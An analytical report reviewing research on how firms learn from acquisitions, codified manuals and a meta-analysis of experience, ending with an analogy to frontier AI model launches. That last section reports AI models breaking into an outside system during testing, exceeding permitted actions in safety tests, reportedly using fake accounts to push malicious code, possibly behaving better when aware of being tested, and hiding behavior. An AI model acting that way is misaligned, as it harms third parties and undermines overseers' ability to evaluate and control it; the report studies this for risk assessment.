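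With these numbers, the check is worth doing once the manual fails to fit more than one deal in ten. Without the check, the manual does more harm than good once it fails to fit more than one in three. A firm that has always bought similar companies may therefore be right to follow its manual without much thought. If it starts to buy different kinds of company, the same manual can become harmful.

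Heimeriks and colleagues drew on in-depth qualitative research to help build their argument, then tested it with a survey of 85 active acquirers. *Benefitting from Acquisition Experience During Integration* (Felker, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) cites their study among those showing that codification or routines can raise or lower performance. Because the survey covered active acquirers, it probably missed firms whose rigid manuals did so much damage that they stopped buying companies. Well-run firms may also be more likely both to review risks and to integrate targets successfully, so the practices may explain only part of their success.

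A master's thesis by Valk describes a serial acquirer in the Dutch legal sector that changed its routines after they failed. The company had forced its targets to adopt its own ways. After reflecting on these failures, it let targets keep their own personnel and computer systems, and it deliberately stopped trying to give everyone the same terms of employment. Valk concludes that the company turned its tacit knowledge into lasting routines. This is a single case, and the new routines could also prove too rigid for a target that needs closer integration.

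### Insight or caution?

Zollo and Winter argued that writing a manual helps because the people who write it learn what causes what. Heimeriks and Schijven (2009), in *Caution or causation*, argue instead that codification mainly makes a firm more careful. On their account, a firm that writes down its past problems begins to look for risks in the next deal, which improves performance even if nobody understands the causes any better. They tested this with fieldwork and a sample of 101 firms that made 2,447 acquisitions, about 24 each.

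The two explanations lead to different predictions and different practical advice. If caution is the whole benefit, firms with more manuals should do no better than others that manage risk equally well. If insight matters too, they should still do better. A firm that wants insight should ask its managers to explain why customers left after the last deal, while a firm that mainly needs caution might get most of the benefit from a list of past problems.

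A firm that has made few acquisitions would also find it easier to learn caution than to learn what went wrong. After one failed conversion, a bank may not know whether the software, the schedule or the staff caused the failure, but it can still decide to test the next conversion more carefully.

In the 2009 paper, codification makes acquirers more careful, while in the 2012 paper it creates inertia that acquirers need separate practices to overcome. The papers don't fully agree, but both effects could occur in the same firm at different times. People who have just written about a failed integration are likely to be alert to its causes, but five years later their successors may see only a list of steps to complete.

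### Who uses the knowledge

Whether a firm benefits from a manual may also depend on who runs its integrations. Bauer and colleagues surveyed managers about 311 acquisitions: 111 by firms in German-speaking countries, 92 by firms in the Nordic countries and 108 by firms in China. They asked how much each firm used written (explicit) and tacit knowledge in its acquisitions, and how centralized its decisions were. They also measured integration capability, the ability to carry out an integration on time and adapt the plan when circumstances change.

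An increase of one standard deviation in tacit knowledge was associated with an increase of 0.33 standard deviations in capability, compared with 0.14 for explicit knowledge. The correlations between each kind of knowledge and the two parts of capability are more informative about rigidity than these overall figures.

| | Carrying out integration on time | Adapting the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | 0.36 | 0.27 |
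| Tacit knowledge | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Explicit knowledge was more closely linked to carrying out a plan than to changing it, and the reverse was true of tacit knowledge. This is consistent with manuals being better at making integration efficient than at helping managers adapt. But even the link between explicit knowledge and adapting was positive, so firms in the survey with more written knowledge did not appear less flexible on average. Firms with more explicit knowledge also tended to have more tacit knowledge (a correlation of 0.31), which may hide some rigidity among firms that rely on manuals alone.

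Tacit knowledge contributed less to capability in decentralized firms. The estimated effect was:

effect of tacit knowledge = 0.325 − 0.122D

Here D is decentralization, in standard deviations from the average. The effect is about 0.45 in a firm one standard deviation more centralized than average and about 0.20 in a firm one standard deviation less centralized. Bauer and colleagues explain this difference by practice. If a company makes twelve acquisitions in six years, the members of a central team can take part in all twelve integrations. If six divisions take turns instead, each division's managers take part in only two, and some may leave before the second.

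The same reasoning suggests that written knowledge should help decentralized firms more. A divisional manager who has never integrated a target can use a template from another division, but a central team that has done the work many times learns little from reading about it. Bauer and colleagues also expect general checklists to do more harm in a centralized firm, because fewer local managers can point out where they don't fit. The paper is inconsistent about what the data show. Its introduction says decentralization makes explicit knowledge more effective, but its abstract says centralization does.

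One manager at each firm described its knowledge and rated its success at the same time. Bauer and colleagues checked for bias more thoroughly than the bank survey had. They compared the ratings with financial records for 58 firms and found correlations between 0.41 and 0.51. They also surveyed a second manager at 17 acquirers, whose answers were reasonably consistent with the first manager's. The results still can't show whether knowledge built capability or capable firms accumulated more knowledge.

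Firms can centralize acquisitions by setting up a department for them. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Trichterborn, Zu Knyphausen-Aufseß and Schweizer, which found that such departments improved firms' acquisition capabilities. A department can keep people with relevant experience together and give someone the job of updating the manual. But it may also have more power to impose that manual on a target, so its staff would need to listen to the people who know the target best.

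### From a manual to a standard approach

Written lessons can do harm only if people use them, and Felker and colleagues point out that they may go unused. To measure how much lessons affect practice, they surveyed 113 manufacturing companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in 2017. The companies had made an average of three or four acquisitions in the previous five years, and nearly half were family firms. Managers reported how much their firm had codified, how routine its integration work had become, and how far it used standard rather than individual approaches to strategy, marketing, research and operations when it integrated a target.

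Codification was strongly linked to standardization (0.44), and routine was more weakly linked (0.22). So written lessons seem to have affected what these firms did, perhaps more than habit did. Felker and colleagues expect standardization to improve performance by making integration more efficient. But critics of codification worry about treating different targets the same way, and the benefit must depend on how similar the targets are. The researchers chose manufacturers because standardization is common in that industry, so the link may be weaker elsewhere.

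Codification was more strongly linked to standardization, and routine less strongly, in firms where acquisitions were central to plans for growth, which Felker and colleagues call a strong strategic intent for acquisitions. A clear plan may help managers choose which written lessons to use. For example, it could keep them from applying a cost-cutting routine to a target bought for its new technology. But if a firm with a strong acquisition program then changes the kind of company it buys, it may also be the firm most likely to apply its old manual to the new targets.

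### Where written rules help and where they harm

Written rules suit some parts of a deal better than others. Heimeriks, Bingham and Laamanen studied this in alliances, conducting 46 interviews with managers and then surveying 192 technology firms with about 3,477 alliances. Written guidelines for choosing a partner and for ending an alliance were associated with more success. Guidelines for managing the partner in between were less useful and could even be associated with worse results.

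They attribute the difference to how predictable each phase is and how much control the firm has over it. When choosing partners, a company can apply the same few questions to every candidate. In its early years, for example, Yahoo refused exclusive partnerships and required that any product from a partnership be free to users. Once the work begins, the partner pursues its own aims and may respond in ways no manual covers. Volkswagen and Suzuki formed an alliance in 2010 to make low-cost cars for Asia, then halted it after they had unexpected trouble understanding each other.

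This seems to conflict with Zollo and Singh's finding that codification helps most when a bank integrates its target deeply, which is also the most complex kind of integration. Control may explain the difference, because a bank can order a target it has acquired to change its computers and products, while a company can't give orders to an alliance partner. Many of these changes are also similar from one bank to the next. If this is right, manuals should help acquirers more with computer conversions than with persuading the target's best employees to stay.

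The target's industry also matters. The Conference Board surveyed 86 acquisition executives, who reported that documenting and sharing past experience helped the people responsible for later integrations. But more than nine in ten said their targets came completely or largely from their own industry, so they were mostly describing deals where past lessons were likely to apply. The Conference Board warned that problems multiply as a firm moves further from its own business. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Companies Are Doing a Better Job of Integrating Mergers and Acquisitions* (2007), the same survey found that serial acquirers adapted their practices to each deal's purpose and size instead of using a single approach.

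| Condition | Likely effect of codification | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The acquirer integrates the target deeply | Helps more | Zollo and Singh |
| The firm has codified a lot | Weakens the habit of repeating decisions | Castellaneta and colleagues |
| The firm has codified only a little | Strengthens that habit | Castellaneta and colleagues |
| The firm reviews risks and passes on tacit knowledge | Helps, with less danger of misuse | Heimeriks and colleagues |
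| The firm lacks such practices | Makes it harder to adapt to the target | Heimeriks and colleagues |
| The task is predictable and under the firm's control | Helps (in alliances) | Heimeriks, Bingham and Laamanen |
| The task depends on how a partner responds | Helps less or harms (in alliances) | Heimeriks, Bingham and Laamanen |

The same deal can meet one condition under which written rules help and another under which they hurt. If a bank fully merges every target and has written only a conversion manual, the manual will probably help it convert the next target's computers more smoothly, but may also make it less likely to ask whether it should convert them at all.

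## What the combined studies say about experience

Much of the case for writing lessons down rests on the claim that acquirers learn little from experience alone. Zollo and Singh found no benefit from earlier deals at US banks, but combined results from dozens of other samples suggest that experience helps slightly on average, and more in some kinds of deal than others.

### A scatter of findings

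The earliest studies, from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, mostly tested whether acquirers move down a learning curve as factories do. Researchers then turned to negative transfer, deliberate learning and learning from other firms, according to *How do firms learn to make acquisitions?* (Barkema and Schijven, 2008). Two of the early studies, by Fowler and Schmidt and by Bruton and colleagues, found that experienced acquirers did better. *The impact of organisational and managerial acquisition experience on MA performance* points out that their samples, one of 42 acquisitions and the other of 51, were too narrow to settle the question.

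Later results conflict. A review by Graebner and colleagues cites studies in which experience improved performance, reduced it or made no difference. It also cites Haleblian and Finkelstein's finding of a U-shaped relationship between experience and performance, and a finding of an inverted U. Schijven's doctoral dissertation, *Acquisition Capability Development*, concludes that experience often seems to be "a suboptimal teacher" in strategic settings such as acquisitions.

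The inverted U comes from a separate 2008 study by Barkema and Schijven of large multinational firms over 40 years. They argue that a firm's first attempt to integrate a target is usually imperfect, because its managers don't yet know enough about the target. These imperfections accumulate with each acquisition until the firm has to reorganize its business units. Reorganizing improved return on assets more when the firm had made many acquisitions since its last reorganization. So an experienced acquirer might do badly because it has too many half-integrated businesses, even if its managers have learned a lot.

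Reviewers sometimes classify the same study in different ways. Graebner and colleagues list a 1996 paper by Barkema, Bell and Pennings both among the positive findings and among those with no significant effect. A paper may report results for several kinds of experience, or from several versions of the same regression, and its classification can depend on which result a reviewer picks.

### How to combine 89 studies

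Langosch and Tumlinson carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies statistically. Unlike a simple count of positive and negative findings, it does not give a study of 24 deals the same weight as one of 9,000. They searched 100 leading business and economics journals for articles from 1980 to 2019 on how an acquirer's experience related to its performance after a deal. The search produced 84 studies, and their bibliographies led to eight more. Where the researchers noticed that papers shared the same data, they kept only the latest, which left 89 studies covering 83,132 acquisitions.

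The studies used different units, so Langosch and Tumlinson converted each result into a partial correlation, the correlation between experience and performance after allowing for the study's other variables:

r = t / √(t² + DF)

Here t is the estimated effect of experience divided by its standard error, and DF is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of deals minus the number of variables. A t of 2, about the minimum for statistical significance, corresponds to a correlation of 0.10 when DF is 396 but only 0.02 when DF is 9,996.

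They then averaged the correlations with a random-effects model, which gives each study this weight:

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

The sampling variance, v, is roughly 1 divided by the number of deals. The other term, τ², measures how much the true effect varies across study settings. The published figures imply that τ² is about 0.004. A study of 10,000 deals therefore counts about three and a half times as much as a study of 100, even though it has a hundred times as many deals.

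The weights reflect only the precision of each study, though Langosch and Tumlinson describe them as accounting for its statistical quality. A large study gets a high weight even if the effect it attributes to experience is due to skill.

### A small positive effect

The average correlation was 0.03. If half of all deals succeed and experienced acquirers make half of them, that would mean 51.5% of experienced acquirers' deals succeed, compared with 48.5% of the others. Langosch and Tumlinson argue that even this small difference matters when firms spend more than $4 trillion a year on acquisitions, as they did in 2018.

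| Group of studies | Number of studies | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89 | 0.03* | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Performance measured by share price | 49 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Performance measured in other ways | 40 | 0.06* | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| – Accounting ratios | 21 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| – Managers' own ratings | 14 | 0.13* | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Deals within one industry | 23 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
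| Deals across many industries | 59 | 0.04* | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Domestic deals | 56 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Cross-border deals | 33 | 0.04* | 0.01 to 0.06 |

*Statistically significant at p < 0.05.

Experience had no clear effect on share prices. Langosch and Tumlinson suggest that investors may not see the value of experience, perhaps because it mostly helps with complicated work inside the firm. Or experienced acquirers may run their targets better but also pay more for them, which would leave their shareholders no better off. The meta-analysis doesn't show which explanation is right.

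The gap may also be smaller than it seems. Langosch and Tumlinson call all the other measures "accounting-based", but these include managers' own ratings, which have by far the strongest link with experience. For accounting ratios such as return on assets, the correlation is only 0.03 and could be due to chance. If managers treat the number of deals they have made as proof of skill, as Zollo argues, experienced managers may rate their deals more generously. But in Zollo's own survey, banks with more deals didn't rate a larger share of them as successes.

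Langosch and Tumlinson calculated 44 averages for different groups of studies, and all 22 of the significant ones were positive. They conclude that there are few or no settings in which experience does harm on average. But the groups overlap heavily, so the 22 results are not independent. If τ² is about 0.004, the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.06 around an average of 0.03. Assuming a normal distribution, roughly three in ten settings would then have a correlation below zero. Some of this spread must come from differences in how researchers measured experience and performance, so the real share may be smaller.

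A single correlation also can't show whether a relationship is curved. If firms with no earlier deals score 2 on performance, firms with five score 0 and firms with ten score 2, the correlation between experience and performance is zero, even though experience matters. Haleblian and Finkelstein's U-shaped result entered the meta-analysis as a correlation of −0.14. We therefore can't learn much from the average about whether performance dips after a firm's first few deals.

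King, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta‐Analytic Integration of Acquisition Performance Prediction*, also found that experience mattered. It was one of 16 factors, including the price premium and the relative size of the two firms, that significantly predicted at least some measures of performance. The effect of every factor except payment in shares often varied from one measure to another. An earlier meta-analysis, by King, Dalton and colleagues in 2004, had found no significant effect of experience, but Langosch and Tumlinson point out that it drew on only seven studies of the subject.

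### Why single studies miss the effect

Most samples are far too small to detect a correlation of 0.03. A study would need about 8,700 deals to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The average study in the meta-analysis had 934, which gives a chance of about 15%. Nearly one in five studies of that size would find a negative correlation by chance. Among the studies that focused mainly on experience, only one had more than 2,500 observations.

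Even in larger samples, experienced acquirers may look worse than they are because they can profitably buy less promising targets, as Langosch and Tumlinson explain. Suppose four targets offer gains of $5 million, $8 million, $11 million and $14 million. Integrating any of them would cost a beginner $10 million and an experienced acquirer $4 million. The beginner would buy only the best two, while the experienced acquirer could profit from all four.

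| | Beginner | Experienced acquirer |
|---|---|---|
| Targets worth buying | 2 | 4 |
| Average gain before integration costs | $12.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Average profit per deal | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Total profit | $5 million | $22 million |

Experience saves $6 million on any given target, but the average profit per deal differs by only $3 million between experienced and inexperienced firms. If researchers measure the gains and leave out the cost of integration, experience appears to do harm.

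Other differences between firms can bias the results in either direction. Firms with more acquisition experience are often integrating several targets at once, which may hurt each deal and hide the benefit of what they have learned. But if intelligent chief executives make more acquisitions and manage them better, the effect of their intelligence will look like an effect of experience.

Researchers could remove many of these differences by comparing each firm's later deals with its own earlier ones. This method, called acquirer fixed effects, controls for anything about a firm that stays the same over time, but not for things that change, such as a growing backlog of unfinished integrations or a decline in the quality of available targets. Langosch and Tumlinson found only two papers that used it.

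Unpublished studies are another possible source of bias. If journals had preferred positive results, the published correlations would probably skew in one direction, particularly in small studies. Langosch and Tumlinson found no such pattern. They also calculated that it would take 147 unpublished studies finding no effect to make their main result statistically insignificant.

### Experience counts for more in complex deals

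Langosch and Tumlinson's second main finding is that experience helps more when acquisitions are more complex. They counted a deal as complex if it crossed national borders or spanned many industries, because the two firms are then likely to differ more.

In studies with neither feature, the correlation was −0.02, which does not differ significantly from zero. It was 0.04 in studies with at least one of the features and 0.07 in studies with both. It was 0.14 in studies that had both features and measured performance by something other than share price.

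This may seem odd, since complex tasks are harder to learn. Langosch and Tumlinson argue that managers already know most of what a simple acquisition requires, so another deal teaches them little. On an 80% learning curve, a beginner's cost falls from 100 to 80 after one repetition. If managers' ordinary business experience is equivalent to making seven acquisitions, their first real one is the eighth unit on the curve, and their second lowers the cost only from 51.2 to 49.3. Langosch and Tumlinson also cite a study by Nembhard, which found that experienced textile workers learned new tasks faster than inexperienced ones, especially when the tasks were complex.

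The figure of 0.14 is less certain than the general pattern. About half of the studies that fit its description used managers' own ratings, the measure most favorable to experience. Langosch and Tumlinson also classified whole studies, not individual deals, so a study of "many industries" may include plenty of purchases within the acquirer's own industry. They argue this mixing makes the difference between simple and complex deals look smaller than it is.

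Zollo and Winter predicted almost the opposite, that experience would lose more of its value than written lessons as tasks became more varied and the causes of their results harder to identify. But they meant unwritten experience, while most of the studies in the meta-analysis counted past deals. Firms with more deals also tend to write more manuals, so the estimated effect of past deals may include some of the benefit of writing. Both claims could be true if experienced acquirers do better in complex deals partly because they have written down what they learned.

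### Returning to the same industry

A count of past deals also treats every deal as equally relevant. Cai, Li and Zhou avoided this in *Learning-by-doing* by separating experience in the target's industry from experience elsewhere. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Learning by Doing in Mergers and Acquisitions*, they studied 20,663 acquisitions, including small deals, by 4,536 US firms between 1994 and 2019.

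In diversifying acquisitions, which take the acquirer into a different industry, acquirers that had already bought a company in the target's industry had announcement returns 0.72 percentage points higher. For the average acquirer, that was worth $2.07 million to shareholders. Experience in other industries brought no such gain, and experience didn't improve returns on horizontal acquisitions, in which both firms are in the same industry.

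Counting all past deals equally could help explain why so many studies find no effect of experience on share prices. A manufacturer that has bought nine other manufacturers and one software company has ten deals' experience on a simple count, but only one of those deals may be much help when it buys a second software company. Zollo's dissertation found a similar pattern among banks. Earlier acquisitions in a bank's own local markets improved profits, while those elsewhere did not. Cai and colleagues, however, found no benefit from experience in horizontal deals, which are also close to the acquirer's existing business.

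An acquirer could gain from experience by finding targets that are worth more to it, or by negotiating a lower price. Cai, Li and Zhou call these synergy creation and synergy capture. To tell them apart, they looked at the combined return to the acquirer and target, and at how the two sides divided it. The combined return was larger when the acquirer was experienced, but the division didn't depend on experience. Better negotiation alone would have given experienced acquirers a larger share of the same total, so they had probably chosen better targets or, in investors' judgment, would run them better.

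The result depended on including small acquisitions. Researchers who leave them out may classify a firm as a beginner when it has already bought several small companies in the industry. Ellis and colleagues found that experience with small deals could hurt a later large one, but they studied a different problem. Small purchases may teach a firm about an unfamiliar industry while leaving it with an integration plan that doesn't suit a large target.

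The sample contains 8,532 pairs of acquirer and target industry, with an average of about 2.4 deals per pair. Most of the evidence must therefore concern a firm's first few purchases in an industry, and less of it shows whether the tenth still helps. Firms that did badly in an industry the first time may also stay away from it, which would make the returning firms look better even if they had learned nothing. The study measured only announcement returns, which come before integration.

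### Why returns fall over a series of deals

Returns tend to fall from one deal to the next, which is strange if experience helps. Finance researchers have offered several explanations, more than one of which may apply.

Hubris is overconfidence in one's own estimate of a target's value. Suppose a target is worth $100 million to any buyer, and five bidders estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. If each bids its own estimate, the most optimistic one wins and overpays by $20 million. A careful bidder would bid below its estimate to allow for this, but a chief executive whose earlier deals went well may see no need to.

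Returns may also fall because the acquirer has already bought the best targets, even if it gets better at integration with every deal.

A third possibility is that investors anticipate the deals. If they think there is an 80% chance that a frequent acquirer will make a purchase worth $10 million to it, the share price already includes $8 million of the gain, and the announcement adds only the remaining $2 million. Anticipation can shrink the announcement gain from a good deal but can't turn it into a loss, so it doesn't explain the average loss that Billett and Qian found on chief executives' later acquisitions.

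Cai, Li and Zhou found that returns fell only in horizontal acquisitions, which helps separate these explanations. Hubris alone would not produce that pattern, because an overconfident chief executive would be expected to overpay in other industries too. Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident executives were especially likely to buy companies outside their main business. A shortage of targets fits better, because an acquirer's own industry contains a limited number of companies. Anticipation also fits better, because investors can most easily foresee another purchase of the same kind.

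Some acquirers may also be persistently better than others without having learned from their deals. *M&A Experience and Firm Performance*, a student thesis on 9,808 completed deals by listed companies, separated successful from unsuccessful experience. Firms with more successful experience had a higher return on assets three years after an acquisition, but unsuccessful experience didn't have the inverted U-shaped effect the thesis predicted. If firms learned from their deals, one might expect them to learn from failures too. But a firm that has always been good at acquisitions will have more past successes and is likely to do well next time.

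In Zollo's bank survey, by contrast, more past success was associated with lower returns, but he relied on managers' opinions of their own deals. To separate learning from lasting skill, researchers would need to follow the same acquirers over time and check whether their results improve on deals of similar quality.

### Deliberate learning compared with experience

Even if experience helps, deliberate efforts to learn, such as writing down lessons, may help more. In another meta-analysis, *Experiential learning, M&A performance, and post-acquisition integration strategy*, Schweizer, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that deliberate investment in learning tended to be more effective than accumulating experience. They also found that deeper integration was associated with better performance at firms where learning from experience was more developed. Zollo and Singh reported a similar pattern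 for codification.

According to Bauer and colleagues, the same meta-analysis found no significant link between tacit learning and experience accumulation, so a firm can make many acquisitions without its staff gaining much practical know-how. Their own survey found that tacit knowledge contributed more than written knowledge to a firm's ability to integrate targets. This is consistent with the advantage of deliberate learning, because the survey measured how much tacit knowledge firms used, not how many deals they had made. Know-how may be very valuable to the firms that have it, even though the number of past deals is a poor guide to which firms those are.

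### Several papers from one survey

The best-known evidence that written lessons help more than experience is less extensive than the number of papers suggests, because at least four of the studies below use the same survey, Zollo's survey of US banks, and the fifth almost certainly does too.

| Study | Acquisitions | Result for codification |
|---|---|---|
| Zollo's dissertation, 1998 | 577 reported by the banks | Better ratings, and higher profits when integration was complete |
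| Singh and Zollo, 1998 | 183 | Better performance when integration was extensive |
| Zollo and Leshchinskii, 2000 | 579 | Better performance |
| Zollo and Singh, 2004 | 228 | Better performance, especially with deep integration |
| Zollo, 2005 and 2009 | 167 | Less harm from a high opinion of past deals |

Zollo and Reuer's 2010 study of alliance experience probably uses the same data. Graebner and colleagues quote the same survey question as the measure of integration in that study, in Zollo and Singh's, and in Zollo's 2009 article. Castellaneta and colleagues' work on US bank mergers may also use these data.

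If five independent studies each had a 5% chance of finding an effect that didn't exist, the chance that all five would find one would be about one in three million. When the studies share a sample, that chance could be close to 5%. If the surveyed banks that wrote manuals happened to be better run, every paper would contain the same error. The papers still complement one another because they test different measures and questions, but they can't show whether another group of acquirers would produce the same result.

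The overlap also affects Langosch and Tumlinson's meta-analysis, which removed duplicates for three other pairs of papers but counted Zollo and Singh, Zollo's 2009 article, and Zollo and Reuer separately. The correlations between experience and performance in these papers were −0.15, 0.14 and −0.17. The meta-analysis's own rule for duplicates would have kept only the latest paper. The other two correlations nearly cancel out, so removing them would hardly change the overall average.

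Langosch and Tumlinson's table of studies also lists Zollo and Singh's article as covering 577 cross-border deals in several industries, but the article analyzed 228 mergers between US banks. The error overstates the article's precision and puts it among the complex settings. Because the article's correlation is negative, misclassifying it would make experience look less useful in complex deals than it is, so the error can't explain the pattern they found.

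Studies outside the survey also support codification, including Walston's study of hospitals and the surveys of active acquirers by Heimeriks and colleagues. But among studies of acquisitions, the stronger claim that written lessons help while experience does not is based mainly on data from these banks. The banks bought within one country and one industry, and Langosch and Tumlinson found that experience had no benefit on average in studies of such acquisitions. A firm that buys abroad or in several industries may well learn more from its past deals than the banks did.

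## How far frontier AI launches resemble acquisitions

Whether a firm learns from experience seems to depend on the task, so research on acquisitions may also apply to other tasks that are rare, varied and hard to judge. One such task may be launching a frontier AI model, as when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new model to users. If a developer launches few models, each model differs from the last, and nobody can easily tell whether a launch was safe, practice alone may teach the developer little. In that case, having launched twenty models rather than two wouldn't in itself make a developer safer, although its managers might feel much more confident.

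No published study seems to have compared frontier AI launches with acquisitions, or measured whether launches become safer as a developer gains experience. The argument is therefore an analogy, and the acquisition research it rests on is divided. Langosch and Tumlinson found that experience helps acquirers a little on average, and more in complex deals, and launching a frontier model is surely complex. But acquisition studies measure profits, share prices and managers' opinions, while the greatest worry about AI is a rare disaster.

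### How often developers launch models

The table lists the leading general-purpose models that three developers launched in 2025. It leaves out smaller and more specialized versions. Models that came out on the same day count as one launch.

| Developer | Launches in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | 5 |
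| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Claude Opus 4.1 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Pro (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) | 3 |

Anthropic launched models at least as fast in 2026. By the end of November it had launched six, not counting related models such as Fable 5. The six were Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

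The banks in Zollo's 2005 paper made one acquisition every 21 months on average. At that pace, a bank would need almost nine years to make as many acquisitions as OpenAI or Anthropic made launches in 2025. Many launches are modest updates, but even a developer that launched something substantially new only once a year would do so more often than the average bank made an acquisition. Launches are not rare by the standard of the acquisition research, so this part of the analogy is weak.

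But frequent launches leave little time to learn from each one. The better-performing acquirers in Hayward's study waited an average of 220 days between deals, while OpenAI and Anthropic launched a model about every ten weeks. Some lessons take much longer than ten weeks to appear. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found in August 2026 that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside computer system during a test in January. By then Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so it could not apply any lesson from the incident to those launches.

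### How much one model differs from the next

OpenAI's first two launches of 2025 were seven weeks apart, and the models differed in nearly every way that matters for safety.

| | GPT-4.5 (February) | o3 (April) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broad knowledge and fluent conversation, but no step-by-step reasoning before it answered | Step-by-step reasoning, with much better results in mathematics, science and programming |
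| Training | Mainly a larger run of learning to predict text | Much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems |
| Tools | Web search and uploaded files | Web search, code and image analysis, which the model could combine within one task |
| First users | Subscribers to a $200-a-month plan, and software developers | Subscribers from the $20-a-month plan up, and software developers |

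Some lessons from GPT-4.5 would still apply to o3, such as how to prepare for a rush of users or stop a model from giving dangerous advice in conversation. Others might mislead the developer. Suppose a developer's last three models only answered questions, and its staff could catch most problems by reading a sample of the answers. The next model can run code for an hour before it replies, and its final answers may look fine even if it deleted someone's files along the way. If staff still read only the answers because that check had worked so well before, they would miss the deletion, which would be an example of negative transfer.

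Other launches change much less. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and METR judged the improvement roughly in line with the existing trend. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview had been much larger, equal to several release cycles of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

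A model that is on trend overall can still differ from its predecessor in particular respects, so a developer can be wrong to expect each new model to behave a little better than the last. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, below Mythos Preview's 54.8%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested in one set of cybersecurity tests.

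A developer can guard against this by stating which future models a conclusion covers. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also applied that assessment to later models, but only within a specified scope. The imaginary bank with a 60-day conversion rule could have avoided trouble the same way. But stating a scope helps only if the developer names the differences that matter, and it may not know these in advance.

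### Finding out what caused a change

Developers often change a model's training data, training methods and safeguards together, so, like a bank that converts computers and replaces managers in the same month, they have trouble telling which change caused a result. XenoSpectrum reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. If a developer credited its training when the cause was awareness, it would apply a false lesson to its next launch.

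But a developer can investigate such a question by running the same model many times and changing one condition at a time, whereas an acquirer can integrate a given target only once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity test. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. If AISI ran a later model 43 times on the same task and saw no such actions, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

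The estimate applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off. Repeating the test would give a more precise rate under those conditions, but it wouldn't give the rate for ordinary users. Developers also can't afford to repeat their largest training runs many times to find out which change made a difference, so they usually have to run training experiments on a smaller scale.

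### Common faults and rare disasters

A developer learns about common faults much faster than an acquirer does. If people have a million conversations with a model each day, a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 will appear about 100 times on the first day. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much.

Sales and user numbers are also available quickly, but like the return on an acquirer's shares when it announces a deal, they may reflect expectations and demand more than hidden problems. A developer could easily come to assume that a popular launch is safe.

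Severe harms may be so rare that a long series of launches without one proves little. Suppose a developer has made 20 launches with no severe event, and that each launch had the same independent chance, p, of causing one. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^20. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the rate at which 20 clean launches would still have a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

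p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The record is therefore compatible with a severe event in up to about 14% of launches. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of launches.

| Launches without a severe event | Highest rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

At five launches a year, a developer would need about 60 years without a severe event to bring the limit down to 1%. The true rate could be far below the limit throughout, but the developer couldn't confirm that from its record.

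A clean record is still some evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of a severe event at each launch, and a careful one has a 1% chance. The careless developer would have a 12% chance of completing 20 launches without an event, and the careful one an 82% chance. After 20 clean launches, someone who first thought the two types equally likely should be about 87% sure that the developer is careful. But if the careless developer's risk were 3% at each launch, they should be only 60% sure. Gross carelessness can therefore be detected from experience much sooner than a smaller difference in risk that would still matter a great deal.

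The calculation also assumes that every past launch resembles the next one and that the developer would notice every severe event. If only the last five launches resemble the next one, the limit is 45%. If the developer would notice only half of all severe events, the limit for 20 launches rises from 14% to 28%. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can count on noticing severe events. He points out that its models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and that the company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

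Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on an argument of this kind. It claims that a severe and widespread hidden fault is unlikely in the current models because Anthropic trained earlier models in similar ways, would probably have detected such a fault in them, and did not find one. This argument needs the same two assumptions as the calculation. The report lists limitations that bear on both, including that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might be better at hiding their behavior than Anthropic believes.

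Anthropic tests its current models directly as well as drawing on its record. If those tests are good, the small number of past launches is less of a problem.

### Why safety is hard to judge before a launch

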